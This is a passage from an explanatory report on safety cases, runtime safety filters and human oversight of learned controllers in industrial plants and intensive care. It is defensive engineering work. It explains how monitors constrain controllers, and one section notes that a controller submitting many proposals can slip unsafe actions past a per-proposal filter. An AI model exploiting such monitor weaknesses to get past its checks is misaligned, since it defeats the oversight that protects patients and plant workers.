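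When a patient was in one of the four conditions, the retrained policy still made the unsafe choice about one time in eight, compared with one in seven for the doctors. A doctor who reviews the advice is meant to catch these errors next. But the records show that doctors often made the same choices themselves, so they may be less likely to reject this kind of advice than an obviously strange dose.

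The comparison with doctors is uncertain. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, which suggests that the label "unsafe" often leaves out something relevant. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill by other measures, so doctors may have tolerated the low pressure on purpose. Some patients may have been near the end of life, despite the team's efforts to exclude them. Doctors may also deliberately raise blood pressure above normal in some patients, such as those with certain kinds of bleeding around the brain. The policy may therefore have avoided some choices that were right for the patient.

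The study also assessed each recommendation in situations that the doctors' treatment had produced, so it can't show where the policy's own choices would lead, just as a replay of old production batches can't. Festor and colleagues did not carry out AMLAS's data-management or deployment stages, and they describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient. Their analysis of four hazards is useful, but a full safety case would need much more.

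### Can a safety case be trusted?

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may collect evidence in its favour and overlook evidence against it. AMLAS is a partial remedy, because developers who follow it start from hazards and state their assumptions and uncertainties. Festor and colleagues did publish evidence against their own system, which still made thousands of unsafe recommendations after retraining. However, the team that built the AI Clinician also helped choose the hazards, and could choose only those that the records would reveal. They acknowledge leaving out others, such as giving a large dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure. A reviewer with no stake in the product is more likely to ask about such omissions. Oskrochi and colleagues propose a central database of makers' safety reports, preferably public, which would make such reviews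 easier.

Another objection is that if experts can write rules that fully define a safe dose, they don't need a learned system to choose it. According to the York account, experts can recognise extremes without knowing the ideal dose. A patient with too much fluid clearly should not get more, for example, but that doesn't settle how much vasopressor to give. A ban on the highest vasopressor dose removes only five of the AI Clinician's 25 possible actions, and at about 84% of the data points none of the four conditions applies, so all 25 remain available. This answers the objection, but it also limits what the safety case can claim, because avoiding four kinds of extreme dose is little evidence that the remaining choices are good.

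A safety case can also go out of date if the maker retrains the model, or if the hospital changes its equipment or the patients it admits. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to the admission criteria, which change with the number of free beds. The standards already deal with such changes in principle, but many hospitals have no safety case to update. DCB0129 requires the maker to manage risks after product changes and reported incidents, and DCB0160 covers updates and the removal of the system.

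### How many hospitals have one

Oskrochi and colleagues used freedom of information requests in early 2025 to ask 239 NHS organisations about their digital tools. In response, 178 organisations reported a total of 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Only 17.3% of the deployments with usable data had safety cases under both standards, and 70.1% had neither. Thirteen organisations, including one with 50 tools, reported that all their tools had both, so full compliance is possible.

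Most of these tools probably don't use machine learning, and a missing document doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous. Organisations also disagreed about what to count, with some large trusts listing three tools and others more than a thousand. Two of the researchers sell clinical safety services and might benefit from stricter enforcement, but the figures came from the NHS organisations. If anything, the figures may be too favourable, because the study counted documents without judging their quality. Oskrochi and colleagues know of safety cases that were barely altered templates, copies from other organisations, or documents that nobody had updated after the system changed.

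A follow-up, BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026), suggests why. Organisations had, on average, the equivalent of one full-time clinical safety officer. With about 83 tools in the average organisation, that leaves roughly three working days a year for each tool. The actual time may be less, since many officers have other duties. Some organisations reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when an upgrade was due. The researchers recommend that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, enforce the standards.

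### Language-model tools

Hospitals are meanwhile adopting tools that are harder to assess, such as ambient voice systems, which listen to a consultation and use a language model to draft the notes. These systems don't set doses, but an error in the notes, such as an omitted allergy, may later lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. NHS England says that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of AI and ambient voice technology. In its consultation, it asks whether the guidance on applying the standards should extend to AI. That question is in the section on guidance, but NHS England expects changes to the requirements themselves to come mainly from answers to another section.

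The stages of AMLAS still make sense for such a tool, but several are harder to complete. The supplier may have built it on another company's language model and so be unable to check the training data. A correct note can take many forms, so testers can't compare each draft with a single right answer. They can still set a narrow requirement, for instance that the tool omits an allergy in fewer than 1 in 10,000 consultations where the patient mentions one. To support that figure with 95% confidence, somebody would have to check the notes from about 30,000 such consultations against the recordings and find no omissions. If the supplier then replaced the language model, those checks would be evidence about the old version.

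## How can a simpler system keep a learned controller within safe limits?

The evidence in a safety case applies to one version of a learned system, so the maker has to repeat much of the work after retraining the system. Engineers can reduce this work by putting a simpler component between the learned controller and the equipment it controls. The controller proposes an action, and the simpler component changes the action if it would break a limit. If this works for every possible proposal, the safety proof only has to cover the simpler component, and engineers can retrain the controller without redoing the proof.

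Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified. It is meant to add protection, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that it does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

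### Fixed limits on actions

The simplest protection is a clamp, which replaces any command outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted one. If a valve's permitted range is 0 to 50% open and the controller outputs 80%, the valve opens to 50%. A clamp needs no model of the process and is easy to test.

But a clamp applies the same limit whatever the state of the process. In the tank from the first section, a half-open valve lets in 20 litres a second, as much as the pump normally draws off. If the pump stops, the level rises by a centimetre a second, and a tank filled to 2 metres overflows after 200 seconds. No fixed limit can rule out an overflow unless it keeps the valve shut. Limiting the valve to half open still helps, because the level rises at most half as fast as with the valve fully open, which gives other protections twice as long to act.

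Fixed limits work better when the harm depends mainly on the amount delivered. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery by pressing a button. An overdose could be fatal, and nobody can verify that a patient will press the button sensibly, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. If the pump delivers 1 milligram per press and then disables the button for 10 minutes, the patient can get at most 6 milligrams an hour. The same limit would apply if a learned controller were pressing the button.

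### Switching to a trusted backup

Sha also helped develop the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple backup that engineers can analyse. A monitor decides which one is in control. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early version that let factories upgrade their control software without stopping production. It includes an anecdote about a plant that rejected an improvement already proven on a pilot plant, partly because the last code change had brought the whole process down. To demonstrate Simplex, the researchers had a computer balance an upright pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into the controller while it ran, and the bugs did not degrade the control.

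Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In a thesis that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The monitor checks only whether the backup could still keep the system safe after a command, not whether the command is a good one. It rejects the command if the backup might not be able to keep the system safe.

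For the tank, the backup could shut the valve. If the valve is fully open and the pump is off, the level rises another 20 centimetres, or 5% of the tank's height, while the valve closes. The monitor must therefore hand over to the backup by 85% to keep the level from passing 90%. The engineers have to plan for this case because the pump might stop while the valve is closing. If the pump were certain to keep drawing its normal 20 litres a second, the level would rise only 1.25 points, and the monitor could wait until 88.75%.

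A learned controller therefore has only as much freedom as the analysis of the backup allows. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this limit by using several backups and calculating the safe region for current conditions while the system runs. In tests on path-following for mobile robots, the system stayed safe even when they injected faults. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes another drawback, that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each application.

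Some of the best practical evidence for this approach comes from aircraft, though these examples don't involve machine learning. The Boeing 777 has a complex normal flight controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, and Sha explains that the aircraft should stay within the range the simpler one can handle. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which the unverified controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

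### Finding a safe plan before acting

A predictive safety filter searches for a new backup plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed a version for a broad class of systems. When the learned controller proposes an action u_L, the filter looks for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖

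subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), every state xᵢ and action uᵢ within its limits, and x_N in S

Here f is a model that predicts the next state, and S is a region in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If a safe plan can begin with the proposed action, the filter leaves that action unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that can begin a safe plan. The filter applies only this first action, u₀, and then plans again. If it finds no safe plan, it carries out the rest of the last plan it found, which ends in S.

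For the tank, S could be every state with the valve shut and the level at or below 90%. Suppose the level is 80%, the pump is off, and the controller's proposed action is to leave the valve fully open for another ten seconds. The level would reach 85% in that time, then rise to exactly 90% while the valve closed, so the filter allows the action. From 82%, the same action would end with the level at 92%, so the filter starts closing the valve instead.

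The filter can use any safe plan, such as closing the valve partway, so it often restricts the controller less than a single fixed backup would. But it has to solve a planning problem at every step. Schoellig and colleagues describe model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation because it only simulates one fixed backup policy to check that the policy would still work after the proposed action.

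### Slowing down near the limit

A control barrier function, h, measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. For a tank that must not exceed 90%, an obvious choice is h = 90 − level. The filter allows an action only if

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each step can use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin, so a system that starts inside the safe region never leaves it.

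Suppose γ = 0.4 and the tank is at 85%, so h = 5. The next value of h must be at least 3, so the next level may not exceed 87%. If the pump is off and the valve moves instantly, opening the valve to 80% for ten seconds would raise the level by four points, to 89%. That is below the 90% limit, but the filter cuts the opening to 40% and the rise to two points. The next two steps can then add at most 1.2 and 0.72 points. The first step could take the level straight to 90% if γ were 1, but could raise it only half a point if γ were 0.1. A smaller γ leaves more room for error but fills the tank more slowly.

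This check takes little computing, but Schoellig and colleagues note that a valid h is generally hard to find for complicated systems and may cover only part of the safe region. Reachability analysis can approximate the whole region by working backwards from the unsafe states over a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, this takes 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

Any filter can also make an actuator jitter if it keeps overriding the learned controller's actions. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that filtering need not reduce long-run performance, because a policy trained behind a perfect filter can do as well as the best safe policy. They saw no safety violations while training in simulation. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would take the system outside the largest possible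 safe region. Real filters are usually more cautious, so they can still reduce performance.

### What the guarantees assume

The filter depends on accurate measurements. Suppose the tank's gauge reads three points low, so the true level is 88% when the gauge reads 85%. The filter still calculates a margin of 5 and allows a two-point rise, which takes the true level to 90%. The next step takes it to 91.2%. As the reading approaches 90%, the true level approaches 93%, but h stays positive, so the filter reports no violation.

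If engineers know that the gauge is never more than three points low, they can use h = 87 − reading instead. This keeps the true level below 90%, but wastes three points of the tank's capacity when the gauge is accurate. A margin like this doesn't help if the gauge freezes, as it did at Buncefield. With the reading stuck at 85%, the filter would keep allowing two more points every ten seconds, and a tank that started at 85% could overflow after 75 seconds. A float switch would prevent this because it doesn't rely on the gauge, which is one reason for plants to have separate shutdown systems.

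The filter's model must also have a known limit on its error. If the predicted level may be half a point too low, the filter must leave a margin of at least half a point. A filter with a poor model can make things worse. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In one noisy test, the unfiltered controller broke the limits in 23% of steps, but adding a standard predictive filter with a simplified, linear model of the cart raised this to 68%. Yin and colleagues blame such failures on short planning horizons, which can let a filter make small corrections until no safe action is left.

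*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) proposes a remedy for filters that can no longer find a safe plan. It adds a second calculation that always has a solution, because it allows temporary violations of the limits at a penalty, and that steers the system back to where the original filter works. This offers a way to recover after a limit has been broken, but the paper demonstrates it only in numerical examples.

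The actuator must be powerful and fast enough too. The worked example let the valve move instantly, but the tank's valve needs 20 seconds to close. If it is fully open at 85% and the filter immediately orders it shut, the level still reaches 88.75% after ten seconds, well above the permitted 87%. No available action satisfies the condition, so h = 90 − level isn't a valid barrier function for this tank. A valid one must include the valve's position v, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open):

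h = 90 − level − 5v²

The last term is how far the level will rise while the valve closes with the pump off. At 85% with the valve fully open, h is already zero.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in simulated pendulums and drones. Its proof that the backup works applies only while the backup needs less than the motor's full power, so the filter switches to the backup before the system reaches that point. The proof also uses a linear model, and one drone, with twelve state variables, failed the numerical check that the proof requires. That drone still flew well without any overrides, but those simulated flights do not guarantee its safety.

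A correct action can come too late. Haroon and colleagues' learned policy chose each action and how long to wait before the next one. A conventional controller that always waited for the policy's average interval failed on all three of the simpler systems, after 1.1 to 2.4 seconds on average. The learned policy succeeded because it acted more often when the system was close to becoming unstable. A filter with a good average response time may therefore still be too slow at those moments.

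Finally, the protection has to keep working when the learned controller fails. Sha requires that faults in the complex software not corrupt the simple component or stop it from running correctly and on time. The filter is useless if the controller can send commands to the valve by another route. Google's cooling system guards against some of these failures by checking actions both in the cloud and on site.

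### Hard, probabilistic and empirical guarantees

If these assumptions hold, a Simplex monitor or a barrier function can guarantee that the system never breaks the limits, while other methods give weaker guarantees.

The strength of a probabilistic guarantee depends on whether it covers each step or the whole run. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter is designed to keep the system within its limits for the whole run with a chosen probability, which is much stronger than the same probability for each step. A system with a 99.9% chance of staying within limits in each minute, independently of the others, has only a 24% chance of getting through a day without a violation.

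The usual constraint in reinforcement learning, a cap on the average penalty for violations, is even weaker. Haroon and colleagues trained a policy this way on the same limit that their filter enforced, and violations reached 35% in the worst case.

An empirical safety result shows only that no violations occurred in the tests. Yin and colleagues, for example, trained a filter by reinforcement learning and tested it in a simulation of four connected tanks. A crude controller that ran at full power for half of each run broke the limits in 94% of steps on its own, but never in 100 runs with the filter. The standard predictive filter also prevented every violation on the tanks, but needed over 100 times as much computing. On a pole-balancing task, the learned filter had no violations even where the standard one failed. However, by the rule of three, 100 runs without a violation can't rule out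 violations in 3% of runs.

Yin and colleagues also derive a test that could turn this into a guarantee. The learned filter solves a small optimisation problem of a known form, so engineers can search mathematically for any safe state and proposed action that would lead outside the safe region. But the test covers only linear systems and requires the system's equations, which the training was meant to do without. It also assumes the filter runs its calculation to completion, whereas the efficient version stops after a fixed number of rounds, such as ten. Yin and colleagues report no completed proof of safety for the filters they tested, so their results are still empirical.

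Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, accept that a learned filter will make mistakes and adjust its caution as it runs. The filter estimates how safe each action is, then compares this with a new estimate one step later. It updates a number αₜ by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the first estimate was too optimistic by more than the current margin, and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ means a wider margin. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each step without an error raises it by 0.01, so in the long run about one step in five is an error.

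In a simulated driving task, a car with no filter spent 287 of every 1,000 steps in states that counted as unsafe. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and the adaptive filter reduced it to between 20 and 54, depending on α. With either filter, the car reached its goal about once per run, compared with about six times without one. The learned safety estimate also determined which steps counted as unsafe, so these figures are not counts of collisions. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft, and they don't certify the backup policy, which is also learned. A guarantee about the long-run average is poor protection for a petrol tank, because a single overflow can cause an explosion.

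### When the sensors can't tell

Some errors are unavoidable however good the filter is. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider two states that the sensors can barely distinguish, and an action that is safe in one but not in the other. Let a be the probability that the filter approves the action in the unsafe state, and β the probability that it refuses it in the safe state. Let δ measure how well the available readings distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

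a + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose the tank's gauge reads 85%, and the filter has no evidence of whether that is accurate or three points too low. A four-point rise is safe from 85% but not from 88%. Because the evidence is the same in both cases (δ = 0), a filter that approves the rise at most 1% of the time when the gauge reads low must also refuse it at least 99% of the time when the gauge is accurate. Adding a second gauge can loosen this limit by increasing δ, but improving the algorithm can't. Without a second gauge, engineers can show that the fault is impossible, allow only actions that are safe in both cases, or hand control to the backup.

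Wan and colleagues also show that checking proposals one at a time can fail if the controller submits many of them. If a filter wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, a controller that submits ten unsafe proposals has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. With 50 proposals, the chance is 92%. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested may have had this problem, because it screened thousands of candidates at each step. The effect was probably much smaller, though, because the same networks evaluated every candidate, so the errors were far from independent. Wan and colleagues solve the problem by calculating the whole set of permitted actions and making sure that every action in it is safe. Engineers can then replace the learned controller at any time without weakening the safety guarantee.

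### From a tank to a patient

Dose limits are the easiest of these protections to use in medicine. A pump can cap the rate of a drug, the total given in an hour, or how quickly the rate changes. A hospital could also build a filter from the four hazards that Festor and colleagues defined for the AI Clinician. Unlike the penalties they used in training, a filter could block every hazardous choice.

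A filter that blocks an action has to replace it with another. If a patient already has too much fluid, the filter can choose a lower dose. But if it blocks a decision to leave low blood pressure untreated, it has to start a treatment, which could harm patients whom doctors have left untreated on purpose.

Many insulin pumps have a protection much like Simplex, called low-glucose suspension. They stop delivering insulin when the sensor's reading is low or the pump predicts that it soon will be. But insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, which causes the same difficulty as the slow valve. A barrier function for a lower limit of 70 milligrams per decilitre would have to include it:

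h = glucose − 70 − expected fall from insulin already given

Suppose a person's glucose is 140, with 2 units of insulin still to act, and each unit lowers glucose by 40. Then h = 140 − 70 − 80 = −10, so glucose may fall too low even if the pump stops at once, unless the person eats sugar. If each unit lowered glucose by only 30, h would be +10 and there would be no need to act. Sensitivity to insulin varies between people and changes with exercise and illness, so engineers can't bound the error as tightly as they can for a tank.

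Stopping the insulin pump is also safe only for a while, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for several hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Shutting the tank's valve has a similar drawback, because a tank that is 90% full holds only six minutes' supply for the rest of the plant. But the operators can then stop the plant's pump as well and leave everything off until they find the fault.

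A patient with sepsis may have no comparable safe state. Stopping a vasopressor may cause blood pressure to collapse, but the current rate may be wrong an hour later. The proofs behind safety filters generally assume that the system starts in a region where some available action can keep it within limits. Many intensive care patients arrive already outside those limits, and no dose will bring some of them back. Steering a patient back within them would require a reliable model of how that patient responds to treatment, which doctors lack. Simple limits can still prevent gross overdoses, but for most other decisions the backup is a clinician, who has to notice the problem in time.

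## Can clinicians and operators catch the system's mistakes?

A person who supervises a learned system has to notice a problem and understand it well enough to choose a better action. They also need the time and authority to take that action, and the skill to do the system's job themselves if it fails completely. In a simulation, experienced doctors caught most grossly unsafe advice when they had several minutes for each patient. But in other experiments, wrong advice often misled people, and nobody can review each action of a controller that acts every second.

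### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would stop unsafe treatment for sepsis. Several of the researchers had also developed the AI Clinician. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each assessed six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation, and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, and each doctor saw four safe ones and two that were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

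Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or asked for a senior colleague's opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. The 92% figure overstates this protection, because doctors asked for help in 40% of cases before they had seen any advice, and a senior colleague may not be free at night. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported the rise from 83% to 92% as statistically significant (p = 0.027), but in the published version it is not (p = 0.08). The test means little either way, because the 92% includes every case in the 83%.

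The safe recommendations that doctors stopped matter too. If 1 in 100 recommendations were unsafe and these rates held, doctors reviewing 1,000 of them would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Some of this is ordinary disagreement, since the doctors' own first choices of dose varied widely. But if the system's advice were better than the doctors' judgement, patients would lose much of the benefit when doctors stopped so many safe recommendations.

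Doctors would probably catch fewer errors on a real ward. The experiment put them under no time pressure, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have raised the stopping rate. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which gave doctors more reason to stay alert than a usable product would. The doctors also knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively.

The screen explained each recommendation, for example by listing the measurements that had influenced it most. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, recorded 37% more glances at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe. But the doctors did not look at the explanations more or go back to the chart and the monitor. They apparently recognised a bad dose from their own knowledge and didn't investigate why the system had suggested it. The study had no comparison group without explanations,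 so it can't show whether the explanations helped.

### Multiplying the barriers

The share of errors that doctors miss is the last figure needed to estimate how often unsafe advice would get through:

P(H) × P(U | H) × P(M | U, H)

Here H means that the patient is in a hazardous condition, U that the system recommends an unsafe dose, and M that the doctor misses it. The first term is 16%, from the study of four hazards in the AI Clinician's records. The second is the retrained policy's rate of unsafe choices in those conditions, about one in eight. The 0.881 from the same study measures something else, but 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 happens to be almost the same. The third term is 0.17 if only stopping the advice counts, and 0.08 if asking for help counts too:

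0.16 × 0.119 × 0.17 = 0.0032

0.16 × 0.119 × 0.08 = 0.0015

Doctors would therefore fail to stop between 1.5 and 3.2 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000 the system makes. At 18 recommendations per stay, the most the original AI Clinician would give, that is about three to six unsafe recommendations for every 100 patients. Not all of these would cause an injury, because the label "unsafe" sometimes covers choices that doctors make for good reasons.

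The calculation assumes that doctors would miss the same share of the policy's real errors as of the errors invented for the experiment, whatever caused them. They may miss more, because doctors often make the same unsafe choices themselves. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated 54% of the time. If they missed the policy's unsafe recommendations at the same rate, about 10 in 1,000 would get through. A faulty blood-pressure reading could also mislead both the policy and the doctor.

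Improving one barrier can weaken another. If better training halved unsafe recommendations, doctors might trust the system more and miss twice the share of those that remained, which would cancel the gain. With no doctor, about 19 in 1,000 would get through, so the real figure could be anywhere up to that. This calculation also leaves out cases where a doctor rejects safe advice and gives a worse dose.

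### Automation bias

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The intensive care experiment tested only errors of commission, since every patient came with a recommendation. The doctors also had to choose a dose before seeing the advice, which may have protected them from automation bias.

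Other experiments have found much larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes one in which wrong AI suggestions cut the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly from about 80% to between 20% and 46%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose diagnoses were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

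The same review finds that trainees and non-specialists accept wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is hard to check. The second finding may explain why the intensive care doctors did so well. An extreme dose is easy to recognise, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suggestion about a faint shadow can only look at the same image again.

Advice can improve decisions on average and still leave people poor at catching the system's mistakes. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time unaided, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. If the advice is correct nine times in ten, the doctor will be right 85% of the time overall. But when the system is wrong, the doctor will correct it only 40% of the time.

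*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of a system's advice don't reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An experiment described in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* suggests one reason. The display showed the algorithm's recommendation as a solid red bar, which influenced participants so strongly that the accompanying explanations had very little effect.

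Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial, compared notes from doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with notes from doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's text. But this doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong assessment.

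### Working without the system

In a US survey cited in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worry that relying on AI will make them worse at their jobs. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

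Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

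Poland suspended its screening programme at the same time, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The patients before and after also differed, and statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for this. Detection rates fell furthest at the two centres where they were initially highest, which could partly be chance, because an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

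Another reason for doubt is that, with the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the software normally helps, a lower rate in both groups suggests that busier schedules or different patients reduced detection overall. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because their comparison groups included doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. They found no fall in the number of advanced adenomas per examination, so the missed growths may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

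Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software's marks. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using AI had lasting effects on doctors in Norway. Thirteen doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 examinations in total. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was significant after adjustment.

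The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. The other doctors had an average of 17 months' more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a decline. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right if unaided performance suffers while doctors are using AI and recovers after they stop. A sudden outage would still be a problem, because it resembles the Polish doctors' days without AI more than the Norwegian doctors' months without it.

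Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, the new methods had developed enough for surgeons to treat many of those complications without opening the abdomen. But if a hospital relies on doctors to correct a dosing system, they still need to know how to choose a dose.

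### Alarms and takeover time in plants

There is much less evidence from plants that use learned controllers. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further errors. It also warns that operators who depend on AI may miss whatever it misses and may lose the skill to run equipment manually. CISA lists these risks without saying how common they are. The nearest evidence on manual skill may come from aviation. In a reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and two colleagues cite research that found heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

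Alarm fatigue develops when people receive so many false alarms that they stop responding properly. If a system raises 30 alarms an hour and each takes two minutes to check, one operator would spend the whole hour checking them. If only one alarm in 50 is real, ignoring an alarm will usually be the right call, so the operator will tend to ignore the real one too.

Takeover time is how long a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and act. When the tank from the first section is filling at its fastest, 2 centimetres a second, somebody must order the valve shut before the level passes 3.8 metres. An operator who needs one minute must get the alarm at 2.6 metres. An operator who needs two minutes must get it at 1.4 metres, which is below the normal level of 2 metres, so the alarm would sound all the time. Moving an alarm closer to normal conditions gives people more time but causes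 more false alarms.

Forecasts like those at TotalEnergies' refinery can give operators extra time, but that time helps only if someone notices the problem. At Buncefield, the level reading stayed frozen for more than two and a half hours before petrol began to spill.

### Approving a change every 15 minutes

During the advisory phase at Yokkaichi, operators could review each recommendation because the column's two valves needed adjusting only about every 15 minutes. If each review takes two minutes, reviewing uses 13% of an operator's time. A controller that acts every second would propose 120 changes during one review. By the time the operator approved the first change, the measurements behind it would be two minutes old, and the level in the tank could have risen by 2.4 metres.

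People can approve individual actions only if the process changes slowly compared with the time a review takes. In faster processes, they can set targets and limits, watch for trends and switch the controller off, but filters and interlocks have to check each action. Intensive care already works partly like this. Doctors usually set a blood pressure target, and nurses adjust the drug to reach it.

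Slow decisions can also add up to too much work. In the intensive care experiment, doctors had about seven minutes for each patient. A doctor with ten patients and hourly recommendations would need 70 minutes every hour to review them with the same care. With recommendations every four hours, the reviews would still take 29% of the doctor's time. A doctor who hurried would probably stop less than 83% of the unsafe advice.

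### Permission to say no

Supervisors may hesitate to overrule a system even when they are allowed to. Operators at Yokkaichi could stop the policy, but some phoned to ask if they were allowed to. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence quoted by the Science Media Centre, said that a doctor who overrules an AI and makes a mistake has to defend that decision, so agreeing with the AI may feel safer.

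Pressure from colleagues can also lead doctors to accept unsafe recommendations. In some of the intensive care trials, the researcher playing the nurse tried up to three times to talk the doctor out of their decision about an unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, had decided to stop the recommendation but then accepted it. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only if a senior doctor is available to consult.

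### Should people handle routine actions at all?

Google's data-centre operators asked for automation to save effort. There is also a safety argument for it, since people who copy settings from one screen to another can mistype them or act too late, and someone who has approved hundreds of good recommendations may barely read the next one. In the Chinese insulin trial, doctors accepted 98.9% of the recommendations, but that rate can't show whether they checked each one and found it sound or had stopped checking.

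The argument for keeping people involved is that they have information the system lacks, for example that a patient is near the end of life or that a contractor is working on a pipe. They also learn what normal operation looks like by doing routine work. An operator who hasn't used the controls for months will probably need longer to take over.

Which argument is stronger depends on what else would catch a mistake. A data centre has fixed limits and an old controller to fall back on, so it loses little protection if nobody approves each change. In sepsis treatment, the doctor's judgement is often the main protection, and fixed rules can't replace it because the right dose is too uncertain.

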